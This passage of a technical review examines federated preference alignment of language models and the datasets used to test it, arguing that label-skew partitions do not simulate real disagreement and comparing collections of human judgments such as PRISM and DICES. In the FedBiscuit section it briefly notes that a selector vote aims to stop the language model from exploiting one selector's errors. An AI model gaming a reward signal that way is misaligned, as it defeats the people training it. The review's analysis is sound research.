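*OpenFedLLM* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to combine alignment training and a range of federated methods in one framework. Its method for learning from preferences, FedDPO, is FedAvg in which each client uses DPO to train on its own records. To save memory, the clients train and exchange only a small set of added weights, called an adapter.

The harmlessness training used HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful or the less harmful of two responses. Five clients held about 161,000 records, and two clients took part in each round. The starting model could follow instructions but had no safety training, and it refused 15.6% of the harmful requests in the AdvBench test. Training on one client's records alone raised this to 31.4%, and FedAvg raised it to 39.0%. The FedAvg model also scored slightly higher on a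 test of helpfulness in conversation than the starting model and the model trained on one client's records.

FedProx, a federated method meant for differing clients, did worse than training alone. It penalizes each client's copy of the model for moving away from the shared one, and the model it produced refused only 19.2% of the harmful requests. Ye and colleagues suspected that the penalty slowed learning. SCAFFOLD, another method for differing clients, reached 44.8%, so FedProx's result does not count against such methods in general.

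When Ye and colleagues divided a single dataset among clients, they split it at random, so the clients' labels, topics, objectives and annotators did not differ by design. The experiment shows that clients with similar data can gain from training together. Ye and colleagues did not claim more than this, and they identified differences in clients' cultural and ethical values as a problem for future work. They suggested grouping clients with similar values, which other researchers soon tried.

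Random divisions can look uneven if the clients are small. Jiang and Sarkar gave each of five clients 120 pairs, either from HH-RLHF or from SHP, a dataset that infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments. They call these clients non-IID in their experiments section, but write in their limitations section that the clients hold "randomly partitioned pairs". In their method, all clients share a base model, and each keeps a private adapter meant to learn that client's preferences.

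On SHP, the method's accuracy ranged from about 75% for the worst client to 85% for the best. Jiang and Sarkar call this spread consistent with differing preferences, but chance could explain most of it. If all five clients had the same underlying accuracy of 80%, the best and worst would typically differ by 8 or 9 points when each is measured on 120 pairs. They also measured accuracy on the pairs used for training, where a private adapter can score well by memorizing. Even so, the method's average of about 80% was slightly below the 82% for ordinary FedDPO. The private adapters did bring the gradients closer to zero, the study's main measure, but that result concerns training rather than differences between users.

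### Dividing by annotator and by topic

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs*, built a benchmark from two datasets and divided each in a different way. The first contains 92,858 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. It records which worker made each comparison, so the benchmark treats each of the 53 workers as a client. This natural partition is very uneven, as one client has 12,985 comparisons and another has a single comparison.

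The second dataset, SHP, compares answers to forum questions and treats the answer with more votes as preferred. Wu and colleagues used 260,814 of its comparisons, from 18 domains, each a forum on one subject. They divided the domains among 200 clients with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.3 and made sure that no two clients had the same question. Each client received between 260 and 4,393 comparisons. The clients differ in topic, which is input skew. Each vote total combines the opinions of many people, so a client does not correspond to a single forum user.

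They tested two training methods on this benchmark. The simpler one, FedBis, trains a binary selector. This is a language model that reads a prompt and two responses and outputs "A" or "B". Each client trains the selector on its own choices, showing it every pair in both orders so that it doesn't learn to favor a position, and the server averages the results. The language model being aligned then writes new responses to the server's own prompts. The server uses the selector to choose between these responses and trains the model on the choices with DPO.

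FedBiscuit trains three or five selectors instead of one, each for a group of similar clients. It first gives every selector some training on randomly chosen clients. After that, it repeats these steps:

1. Each client tests all the selectors on comparisons that it has held back, and reports their losses to the server.
2. The server assigns each client to the selector with the lowest loss. If a group is too large, it moves some clients to their next best choice until the groups are equal in size.
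3. The clients in each group train their selector together for 50 or 100 rounds, and then the server regroups them.

At the end, the selectors vote on each new pair of responses, and the majority decides. Wu and colleagues used the groups to reduce conflict during training, and the vote to make it harder for the language model to exploit any one selector's errors. But this design is poorly suited to protecting a small minority. Because the groups must be equal in size, a tenth of the clients cannot have one of three selectors to themselves, and even if one did represent them, the other two would outvote it.

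A judge model compared each model's summaries with summaries written by people. Gemma-2B, a small language model, won 67% of these comparisons before training. FedDPO reduced this to 49%. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to the clients' records containing responses unlike the model's own. FedBis raised the win rate to 87% with the smallest selector, but FedBiscuit, with three selectors of the same kind, reached only 78%.

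Wu and colleagues attribute the weak benefit of grouping to how the data were collected. The workers who compared the summaries met from time to time to make sure they agreed on what made a good one, so there was little conflict for the groups to reduce. Wu and colleagues conclude that FedBiscuit was better overall on the forum questions, where the clients' topics differed.

The explanation is plausible, but their results support it only weakly. On the summaries, FedBiscuit beat FedBis in 4 of 12 comparisons, which covered two language models, three kinds of selector and two numbers of groups. On the forum task, it won 7 of 12, often by less than the reported margin of error, across two language models, three sets of prompts and two numbers of groups. The type of selector may have mattered more than the amount of disagreement. All the forum results used selectors based on Gemma-2B, and FedBiscuit's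 four wins on the summaries were all four of the comparisons that used Gemma selectors there. With the selector held constant, grouping was at least as useful on the summaries, where the workers held meetings, as on the forum task, where the clients had different topics.

### Dividing by objective

Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, object that methods such as FedBiscuit force a consensus on users who don't have one. To create such users, they divided HH-RLHF by objective. Half of the clients received only comparisons that annotators had judged for helpfulness, and the other half received only comparisons judged for harmlessness. This split is more extreme than most Dirichlet partitions, and it has the advantage that the researchers know which group each client belongs to.

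Their method, FedVPA-GP, tries to discover the groups from the clients' choices. It represents each client by a latent variable, z, a list of 32 numbers that nobody observes directly. A small network estimates z from the differences between the responses that the client chose and those it rejected. The selector then uses z to adjust its scores:

scores for "A" and "B" = scores from the shared selector + adjustment(z)

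A client with few comparisons gives little evidence about its z. Training penalizes estimates that stray from a default distribution, called the prior, and with little data the penalty can outweigh the evidence. All clients then end up with nearly the same z, so it carries no information about their preferences. Koo and colleagues address this in two ways. First, each client's prior is a weighted mixture of other clients' distributions instead of one fixed default, and the client learns which of the others to weight more. Second, the server sorts the clients into two groups, and training pulls the groups' z values toward two separate reference points. In the last stage, the server trains a language model that receives z along with the prompt, so that it can answer different clients differently.

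To test the result, they had a GPT-4 model compare each trained model's responses with its responses before training, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. The table gives the results for ten clients and a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. It includes two of the uneven splits that Koo and colleagues added because equal numbers of clients on each side are unrealistic.

| Clients with helpfulness / harmlessness data | Helpfulness: FedBiscuit | Helpfulness: FedVPA-GP | Harmlessness: FedBiscuit | Harmlessness: FedVPA-GP |
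|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 49% | 66% | 75% | 89% |
| 80% / 20% | 51% | 68% | 70% | 87% |
| 20% / 80% | 44% | 65% | 78% | 90% |

FedBiscuit's results shift toward the majority's objective. When only two of the ten clients had harmlessness data, its harmlessness win rate was 70%, compared with 78% when eight did. FedVPA-GP's rates were 87% and 90%, a much smaller gap. With the larger Gemma-2B and 100 clients, FedVPA-GP's win rates were 60% on helpfulness and 92% on harmlessness, compared with 43% and 76% for FedBiscuit.

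Koo and colleagues also held back ten clients from training, then estimated each one's z from its data without changing the model. Win rates were only 2 or 3 points lower for these new clients than for the clients used in training. An earlier version of the latent-variable approach, without the two remedies, lost 7 points on helpfulness and 9 on harmlessness. Partitioning a dataset makes this kind of test easy, because a researcher can create new users from a known group at will.

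The size of these gains is uncertain. Each evaluation used at most 30 responses, and at a win rate of 68%, a single sample of 30 has a margin of error of about 17 points in either direction. The reported figures are probably averages over several runs, since 30 comparisons can't produce a rate such as 68.25%, but the averages may still be imprecise. The judge's prompt also combined the two objectives in a single question about which response was "more helpful and harmless".

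The partition also favored the method, because Koo and colleagues knew the dataset had two objectives and set the number of groups to two. But the number of groups among real users isn't known in advance. The researchers leave richer sets of preferences to future work.

It is also unclear how the selector's formula produces personal preferences. As written, the adjustment depends on z but not on the two responses, so for a client with a fixed z, it would favor the letter "A" or "B" by the same amount on every pair, whichever response was the harmless one. Some of the improvement may therefore come from other parts of the method. Koo and colleagues show that each remedy raised the win rates when they added it separately, but that comparison doesn't establish what the latent variable contributes.

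### Dividing by the letter of the correct answer

A benchmark published in May 2026 is the clearest case of a partition that doesn't reflect differences in users' preferences. In *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data*, Sherpa.ai (2026) tested its own federated learning platform on medical and financial tasks. The company used a Dirichlet partition to divide each dataset among five simulated institutions. The two medical datasets consist of multiple-choice exam questions, and the company used the letter of the correct option as the class, so one institution might hold mostly questions whose answer is A and another mostly questions whose answer is C.

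The letter of the correct answer on a medical exam depends on the order in which the exam's writers listed the options, so an uneven split by letter doesn't correspond to any difference between hospitals' patients. The classes in the financial datasets were negative, neutral and positive sentiment, and their proportions could plausibly differ between institutions. The company set alpha to 0.7 for one financial dataset and 1.0 for the other three datasets, to reach a level of unevenness that earlier work associated with noticeable effects on training.

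The letter split is still a useful test of training. A model trained mostly on questions whose answer is C can reduce its loss by learning to answer C, without learning any medicine. If five institutions each teach their copies a different habit of this kind, averaging the copies may cancel the habits and keep the medical knowledge, or it may produce a model worse than any of the copies. The institutions all agree on the correct answer to every question, so a researcher can measure the damage by testing the shared model on a common set of questions.

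The averaged models generally did well. For the best medical model, federated training recovered most of the accuracy lost when institutions kept their data apart. On the MedQA exam, the model answered 71.4% of the questions correctly after federated training, compared with 74.0% when it trained on all the data in one place and an average of 65.9% when each institution trained alone. On the other exam, MedMCQA, the figures were 74.2%, 76.3% and 59.3%.

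The comparison doesn't show how much of the loss came from the skewed letters, because an institution training alone also has only a fraction of the questions. To separate the two effects, Sherpa.ai would have needed to keep each institution's number of questions the same but give it an even mixture of letters. The experiments also used one fixed seed, which makes the partition repeatable. But a different draw with the same alpha could give the institutions noticeably different mixtures, so the results may partly reflect luck.

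## The case for using only real people's judgments

A developer who says that a language model serves older Brazilians as well as younger ones is making a claim about what older Brazilians would choose. A simulated annotator can only predict those choices. Somebody has to ask older Brazilians to learn how accurate the predictions are, because an error rate measured on another group may not apply to them. Dividing a dataset among imaginary users avoids the need for prediction, but those users don't belong to any group, so results about them aren't evidence about Brazilians of any age.

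In one early test, a model's prediction of people's answers was far off. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked an Anthropic model how someone from Russia would answer a survey question about sex between unmarried adults. The model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 74% and "morally acceptable" 0.5%. Among the Russians who took the survey, about 31% chose "morally unacceptable" and 42% chose "morally acceptable". Today's models are much stronger and may do better, but showing that would still require answers from real Russians.

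Some researchers also value participation for its own sake. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, describe it as a matter of justice that people have a say in technology that affects them. A simulation can't give them that say, even if it predicts all their judgments correctly. Consultation can also have practical effects. OpenAI reported in 2025 that it had asked more than 1,000 people how its models should behave, then adopted some of the resulting proposals and set others aside.

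### Conversations on topics people chose

For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues used Prolific to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants first described their background, their values and how they wanted AI to behave. The researchers then asked each participant to have six conversations with language models: two about anything, two about something important to them and two about something people around them disagree on. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Since the dataset links each rating to a profile, researchers can group the participants by age, religion or many other traits.

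The participants' favorite models varied by region. One Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher among those in Africa than overall.

Kirk and colleagues also tested how well a model chosen by a few people suits others. They drew samples from a representative group of Americans and let each sample pick the model it rated highest on average. Smaller samples were more likely to pick a worse model. Compared with representative samples of the same size, samples of 100 white participants picked models that suited the whole population better but suited non-white participants worse, a loss that an average over the whole population would have hidden.

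A newer collection, HUMAINE, is much larger but covers only the United States and Britain. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), who work at Prolific, had 23,404 participants compare 28 models. Each participant sent the same messages to two unnamed models at once, then picked a winner or declared a tie. Rankings varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over.

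Some of these differences may come from topic rather than preference. Participants in both studies chose their own topics, and a model may be better at the ones younger people bring up.

### Why groups need to judge the same items

Suppose that two groups ask a model for recipes and for answers about religion. Both groups approve of 90% of the recipes and 50% of the answers about religion. Recipes make up 80% of the first group's requests but only 20% of the second's. Their overall approval rates are then:

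first group: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82%

second group: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 58%

The 24-point gap comes entirely from input skew. Equal approval rates can also hide real disagreement. If two groups judge the same ten answers, both have a 50% approval rate when one group approves of only five and the other approves of only the other five.

When members of both groups judge the same items, the distribution of items, P(x), is the same for both. Any difference in their verdicts on an item, beyond chance, therefore comes from how each group judges it, P(y|x). Without shared items, researchers have to adjust for topic statistically and hope they have measured everything relevant.

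PRISM has almost no overlap of this kind, because participants wrote their own prompts. Kirk and colleagues looked for prompts with the same meaning. In one case, seven religious and seven irreligious participants had all asked whether God exists. They found that people's preferences still differed when the question was the same. But the participants may not have seen the same answers, so some of the difference may come from the answers themselves.

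To build DICES-350, the smaller of the two collections in *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans each read the same 350 conversations, in which a person had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and other risks, and a single "yes" counted as a verdict of unsafe. The team removed 19 raters for careless work, which left 104 verdicts on every conversation. Most annotation projects collect three to five. The raters' majority verdict differed from a safety expert's on 34% of the conversations, usually because only the expert considered the conversation unsafe.

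Even when all raters judge the same conversations, it is hard to tell a group's view from individual variation. DICES-350 has 21 Asian and 25 white raters. If both groups were equally likely to call a conversation unsafe, the shares doing so could still differ by almost 30 percentage points by chance. A pattern therefore has to hold across many conversations before it suggests a group difference. Other researchers have used statistical models to test how much of the disagreement group membership explains. Raters also make mistakes. Aroyo and colleagues removed those who gave every conversation the same label, which is a reasonable sign of inattention, but this rule would also exclude someone who sincerely found nothing unsafe.

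DICES records whether people find a conversation safe, not which response they would choose. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, collected such choices from nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of the study's 60 everyday prompts, so each prompt received about 5,000 choices. The options for each prompt were a balanced response, two responses that leaned toward opposite values, and a language model's ordinary response. To someone struggling with a loss, for example, one response might offer the support of faith and another might say that healing takes time.

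In all five countries, substantial numbers of people leaned toward each side. This is strong evidence that people have conflicting preferences over identical responses, and much of the conflict was within countries. However, the team had curated the responses by hand to differ in values, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary responses would divide people.

People may disagree less about ordinary responses because the responses are so similar. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues sampled four responses to a prompt from the same model, only 15% of the sets included one that leaned toward traditional values, averaged across 21 models. If all four responses are secular, a religious annotator and a secular one may pick the same response, and a dataset of real people's judgments will record agreement even if the religious annotator would have preferred a more traditional response.

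To fix this, the team asked one model to write four responses at once that represented diverse values, which raised the share of sets with a traditional response to 60%. To test whether this helped training, they had GPT-4o choose the response closer to a given value and fine-tuned models on its choices. Models trained on ordinary responses barely moved toward the value, while those trained on the more varied sets beat the original model in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. The experiment shows what a model can learn from each kind of response set, but because GPT-4o made the choices, it doesn't show which responses people would have chosen.

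The team then used the more varied responses to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, compared with four per pair in MultiPref. Ten people are enough to show that there is disagreement, but often too few to show which groups disagree. If a group makes up a tenth of the annotators, a random sample of ten will include none of its members about 35% of the time.

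### Opinion surveys

Polling organizations have long asked large samples of people the same questions. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) turned 15 Pew Research Center polls into OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions with the answers of 60 demographic groups in the United States. Durmus and colleagues did the same across countries with GlobalOpinionQA, which has 2,556 questions from Pew and the World Values Survey. GlobalOpinionQA is still in use. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026), a paper on matching models to the spread of human opinion, tests its method on 2,088 of the questions.

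Respondents answer the same questions, so their disagreement is easy to see. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy. But GlobalOpinionQA stores only each country's average, so a researcher can't use it to compare older and younger Russians.

To compare a model with a group, Santurkar and colleagues take the probability that the model gives to each answer and measure how far it would have to move to match the group's answers:

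alignment = average over questions of [1 − distance / (number of answers − 1)]

Suppose a question has four answers, from "a great deal" to "not at all", and a group splits evenly between the top two. If a model always picks "a great deal", half of its probability has to move one step to match the group. The distance is 0.5 and the score is 1 − 0.5/3, or about 0.83. A model can thus score well while never giving the answer that half the group chose. This matters for interpreting the results of Zollo and colleagues, whose simulated users score about as well on a similar measure.

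Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models, all now obsolete. The groups whose opinions the models matched worst included people over 65, widowed people and Mormons. Other researchers have since trained models on the survey groups' answers.

The main objection to using surveys this way is that an opinion isn't a rating of a model's response. A person who supports a universal basic income may still want a chatbot to give both sides. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI project, asked people from 19 countries to rate criteria for good answers to contested questions. When the question was whether a basic income would help the US economy, participants on average favored giving arguments for and against and opposed taking one side. PRISM's participants also varied widely in how important they thought it was for a model to reflect their values, with an average rating of 54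 on a scale of 0 to 100. Santurkar and colleagues say it is an open question whether alignment on multiple-choice questions carries over to ordinary conversation.

The main collections differ most in how many people judge each item:

| Collection | People | What they judged | Judges per item | Known about them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500, born in 75 countries | Answers in their own conversations | 1 | Detailed personal profile |
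| HUMAINE | 23,404 in the US and Britain | Two models in their own conversation | 1 | Age, ethnicity, politics, country |
| DICES-350 | 104 in the US after filtering | Safety of set conversations | 104 | Age group, gender, ethnicity |
| DICES-990 | 173 in the US and India before filtering | Safety of set conversations | 60–70 | Mainly country and gender |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 in five countries | Four responses to set and personal prompts | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | Age, gender, ethnicity, country |
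| OpinionQA | Usually thousands per poll, in the US | Survey questions | Usually thousands | Membership of 60 groups |
| GlobalOpinionQA | Thousands in many countries | Survey questions | Varies by country | Country |

### Letting real people define the clients

Researchers who test federated learning can also use real judgments by making each client a real person, institution or community. Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, a review of how data affects federated training, recommend using these natural partitions as the main test wherever possible. Real clients differ in several connected ways. For example, a hospital with few patients may also have unusual equipment and no cases of some diseases. A Dirichlet partition with a fixed alpha mainly changes the label proportions, so training often goes more smoothly than in a real deployment,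 and researchers may overestimate the model's accuracy.

Nguyen and colleagues would keep Dirichlet partitions for controlled comparisons and have researchers clearly report alpha, the random seed, the classes each client holds and the clients' sizes. They acknowledge that natural partitions are harder to control and to compare across papers. They describe a compromise in which researchers who have only a central dataset learn the mixture of labels from clients in a live system and divide the central data to match.

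The advice is sensible, but natural partitions aren't always harder to train on. McMahan and colleagues' Shakespeare model trained faster when each client was a speaking role than when they shuffled the lines across clients. Natural partitions also don't guarantee conflicting preferences. Wu and colleagues made each client a real worker, but the workers had met to agree on what makes a good summary.

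The choice of dataset matters as much as the choice of partition. If a researcher makes each PRISM participant a client, the clients will differ in their prompts as well as their preferences, and the typical client will have only 19 comparisons. If each DICES-350 rater is a client, all clients rate the same conversations, so only their ratings differ. DICES-350 is therefore unusually good for isolating conflict between raters, though its labels cover only safety.

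*Why Distributed LLM Post-Training and Decentralized Alignment Are Now Essential* (Jiang, Liu and Sarkar, 2026) proposes a benchmark that would divide preference data by language, domain or demographics. Researchers would report average accuracy, accuracy for the worst-served client, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups. This would improve on a single overall score, but the three divisions test different things. Dividing by domain mainly creates input skew, while dividing by demographics can reveal conflicting preferences if the groups judge the same items.

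Jiang and colleagues suggest using HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, but these datasets are also a poor fit for their proposal. According to Zhang, Milli and colleagues, HH-RLHF is entirely in English, has one annotator per prompt and doesn't separate the judgments by annotator, so nobody can divide it by language or demographics. UltraFeedback contains feedback from AI. PRISM and Community Alignment would suit the proposal better. In a small experiment, Jiang and colleagues gave three simulated clients mostly HH-RLHF data and two mostly SHP data. They call the result genuine preference heterogeneity, but the two datasets contain different prompts and responses, so the result can't show that the two groups of annotators would disagree about the same ones.

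### New outputs and missing people

Recorded judgments go out of date as models change. PRISM's participants rated models from 2023, whose answers the researchers had limited to about 50 words. A developer could train a reward model on those ratings to score a new model's answers, but the scores would be predictions, so the reward model would itself be a simulated annotator.

Another solution is to keep asking people. Petrova and colleagues do this by adding new models to HUMAINE as they appear. The cost needn't be prohibitive. PRISM paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, or about £16,000 for 1,500 people, excluding fees and the researchers' time. A developer could afford that for a finished model, but hardly for each of the many versions produced during training.

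CoVal offers a partial solution by recording people's reasons as well as their choices. For each of 986 prompts, it has about 15 criteria that say what a response should do or avoid, with ratings of how much each one matters. A developer can score a new response against these criteria. Hitzig and colleagues tested this on new responses to 140 of the prompts. The higher-scoring response matched an individual's preference a little over 60% of the time and the crowd's combined ranking about 75% of the time. The new responses were rewrites of an earlier favorite, so the test doesn't show how well the criteria would work on a very different model. Because the scores use average ratings, they are also better suited to predicting the crowd's preferences than a dissenting group's.

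Small groups remain a problem in every collection. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) counts 12 Middle Eastern participants and 8 Indigenous people or Pacific Islanders among 1,303 PRISM raters. Combining traits shrinks the groups further. Aroyo and colleagues aimed for ten people in each of 12 combinations of age group and ethnicity, but averaged fewer than eight after filtering. Such combinations can matter. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, young Black raters' agreement with one another, relative to their agreement with outsiders, was considerably higher than that of young raters as a whole.

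Researchers sometimes leave out groups that are too small to give stable results, as *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) does in its study of how well models imitate demographic groups. This is statistically sound, but a worst-group score then covers only the groups large enough to measure.

The people who take part may also differ from those who don't. PRISM's participants all speak English and do paid tasks online, and they are disproportionately white, Western and educated. National surveys reach a broader public. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) tried to combine that reach with the format of preference data. They used language models to turn survey answers from 100 people in each of 20 countries into about 500,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a dispreferred response. The values come from real people, but those people never saw the responses. The conversion also lost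 some information. In a test with five countries, a classifier identified a respondent's country 89% of the time from the survey answers and 78% of the time from the generated data.

Agarwal and colleagues then trained a model for each of those five countries and asked people in India, Brazil and Japan which responses were more typical of their country's values. Their answers show what they believe about their compatriots, which may differ from what they want for themselves. Prolific had too few participants in the other two countries, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, so a language model scored the models trained for those countries, but no Malaysians or Zimbabweans did.

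## Do uneven label proportions reflect different preferences?

Dividing a dataset by label can make one simulated client look like a cautious user and another like a permissive one, but label proportions don't reliably show what a client prefers. Two clients can hold very different proportions of refusals and still agree about every prompt, or hold equal proportions and disagree about most of them. An uneven partition is therefore not a reliable substitute for asking people from different groups, though it costs less.

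### Agreement with uneven labels, conflict with even ones

Suppose that the annotators at two clients all want a model to refuse the same 20% of medical prompts and the same 80% of prompts about weapons. Weapons make up 90% of the prompts at the first client and 10% at the second. The proportion of refusal labels is then:

first client: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%

second client: 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26%

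If the clients exchanged prompts, no annotator would label any of them differently. The whole gap of 48 points comes from input skew.

Now suppose that both clients have equal numbers of medical and weapons prompts, but opposite rules. Annotators at the first client still want refusals on 20% of medical prompts and 80% of weapons prompts, while those at the second want them on 80% and 20%:

first client: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 50%

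second client: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50%

The clients have no label skew, yet they disagree about at least 60% of the prompts, because on each topic they can agree to refuse at most 20% and to answer at most another 20%. Label skew is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for conflicting preferences.

The two situations need different remedies. When the clients agree, a single model could match every label at both. If it performs badly for one of them, the training is at fault, and a better method or more data might fix it. Giving each client its own model could make things worse, because the second client has few weapons prompts to train on.

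When the clients have opposite rules, training cannot produce a shared model that satisfies both. The model can agree with both on at most 40% of the prompts and with only one on the rest, so its average agreement with them can't exceed 70%. *Global Federated Learning Strategies for Building Efficient Personalized Models* (2026) states more generally that a single language model cannot satisfy all clients when their preferences differ. The developer has to favor one client, compromise, or let the model behave differently for each.

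### What a split by label can imitate

*Data Heterogeneity and Forgotten Labels in Split Federated Learning* (2025) defines label skew as a difference in P(y) between clients, and requires P(x|y) to stay the same. Zhu and colleagues define it the same way. P(x|y) is the distribution of items within a label, such as which prompts appear among the refusals. A Dirichlet partition by label meets this condition, apart from chance variation, because every client's refusals are a random sample from the same pool.

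Label skew in this sense overlaps with conflicting preferences, and Bayes' rule shows by how much. The rule reverses a conditional probability:

P(refuse | x) = P(x | refuse) × P(refuse) / P(x)

Dividing this by the same expression for "comply" removes P(x) and leaves the odds of a refusal label for item x:

odds of refusal for x = [P(x | refuse) / P(x | comply)] × [P(refuse) / P(comply)]

The first bracket is the same for every client, since P(x|y) doesn't vary. The second bracket depends on the client but not on the item. Moving from one client to another therefore multiplies every item's odds by the same number, which adds the same constant to every item's log-odds.

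For example, suppose half the labels in a dataset are refusals, but 80% of one client's labels are. The overall odds of a refusal label rise from 1 in the dataset to 4 for the client, so the odds for each item are four times as high. An item with a 20% chance of a refusal label has odds of 0.25, which become 1, or a 50% chance.

The same thing happens if a researcher divides the labels by hand. Suppose ten annotators judged each prompt. One client receives 80% of the refusal labels and 20% of the compliance labels, and another client receives the rest. If two of the ten annotators wanted a refusal on some prompt, the first client can expect 1.6 of the two refusal labels and 1.6 of the eight compliance labels, an equal number of each. The table gives the refusal rates for three such prompts.

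| Prompt | Whole dataset | Client with 80% refusals | Client with 20% refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most annotators would answer | 20% | 50% | 6% |
| Annotators split evenly | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Most annotators would refuse | 90% | 97.3% | 69% |

The client with 80% refusals resembles a group of people who are stricter about everything by the same amount. Some real groups may differ in roughly this way, so the simulation has some value. However, every client in it ranks the prompts in the same order by how inclined it is to refuse them.

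People with different values often rank things differently. One group may object more to a joke about religion than to a question about drugs, while another objects more to the question. No split by label could reproduce the opposite rules in the earlier example, because such a split multiplies the odds of refusal by the same constant for every prompt. In that example, going from the first client to the second multiplies the odds by 16 for a medical prompt and divides them by 16 for a weapons prompt.

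The simulation is imperfect even as a model of strictness. A strict person and a lenient one can judge the same prompts differently, but in the partition the strict client also has a different mix of prompts. On average, it receives 7.4 of the ten labels for the prompt that most annotators would refuse, but only 3.2 of the ten for the prompt that most would answer.

All this assumes that the dataset contains several labels for each item. Often it has only one, because a single annotator judged the item or the researchers kept only the majority vote. The odds of refusal are then zero or infinite, and multiplying them by four changes nothing. A prompt labeled for refusal has that label whichever client receives it. The partition sends each record to only one client, so no other client has a conflicting label for it. The user who seems strict just has more of the prompts that annotators wanted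 the model to refuse.

A model trained on that client's records may still refuse too often, because guessing "refuse" would be right 80% of the time. This is a problem for federated training, but it is not evidence of what any annotator wanted.

### Choices between two responses

Pairwise preference data adds another difficulty because the label is usually "A" or "B", and which response gets which letter depends on the order in which the researchers displayed them. An annotator who always picks the shorter response will choose A in 90% of pairs if the shorter response comes first in 90% of them, but in only 10% if it comes first in 10%, even though the annotator's preference is the same.

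Dividing such data by letter has the effect derived above, this time on the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B + c)

The constant c is positive for a client with mostly A labels and negative for a client with mostly B labels. It shifts the preference toward the first or the second response regardless of what either one says. So the partition at most simulates people who habitually pick the first or the second option.

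Many researchers remove this habit from their training data by including every pair in both orders, as Wu and colleagues did when they trained their selector. Each pair then produces one A label and one B label, so every client has exactly 50% of each, however much their preferences differ. P(y) therefore contains no information about preferences, although P(y|x) may differ completely between clients.

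A researcher can avoid the problem by having the label record what kind of response won, for example "the refusal won" or "the answer won". The constant then acts as a bonus for refusals, which is at least a preference a person could have. But this works only for pairs that contain one refusal and one answer. Also, if each pair has a single recorded choice, dividing the data still doesn't change which response won.

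The choice of label is also somewhat arbitrary. The same record might count as a win for the refusal, for the shorter response and for the more formal one. A partition that is very uneven by one of these labels may be nearly even by another, so the label skew of a preference dataset depends on which feature the researcher counts.

### Handwriting and other differences that labels miss

Experiments with images confirm that label proportions can be a poor guide to how much clients differ. *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?* (Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues, 2021) compared a natural and an artificial partition of EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters that records who wrote each one. In the natural partition, each writer was a client. The artificial partition used a Dirichlet distribution to divide the same digits among clients by label.

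They kept a fifth of the clients out of training and held back some images from the rest. They then measured what they call the participation gap, the difference between a model's accuracy on the held-back images and its accuracy on the excluded clients' images. The model saw neither set of images in training, so a gap suggests that it has adapted to the particular clients it was trained on.

With writers as clients, the model recognized 99.6% of the held-back digits from writers who had taken part and 98.9% of the digits from new writers, so the error rate rose from 0.4% to 1.1%. The difference was concentrated in a few people. At the fifth percentile of clients, accuracy was 100% for writers who had taken part and 91.7% for new ones. Yuan and colleagues found no significant participation gap with the artificial partition, even though it had more label skew than the natural one.

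Yuan and colleagues' explanation is that each writer has a style, and splitting the data by label mixes those styles. An artificial client with many sevens has sevens from many different people, so a new client of the same kind brings little that the model hasn't seen. They supported this by estimating the entropy of each client's images, a measure of how varied they are. The average was 48 nats for the artificial clients and 44 for the writers. Each writer's images were therefore less varied on average, even though the writers' label proportions were less extreme.

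The experiment shows that a partition can look more uneven than reality by one measure while leaving out the differences that matter for new users. It is not direct evidence about preferences, because two writers who draw a seven differently still agree that it is a seven. Their difference is in P(x|y), the distribution of images given the label, which a split by label holds constant.

In *Rethinking Data Heterogeneity in Federated Learning*, Morafah, Vahidian and colleagues (2022) go further and argue that dissimilar labels don't necessarily make data heterogeneous. They tested FedAvg on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle. FedAvg's average accuracy was 88.2% when clients had similar data and 83.6% with conventional label skew, in which each client received two blocks of images from any of the classes. It fell to 75.5% when each client's two blocks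 had to be both animals or both vehicles. Each client still had two blocks, so the extra loss came from which classes were grouped together.

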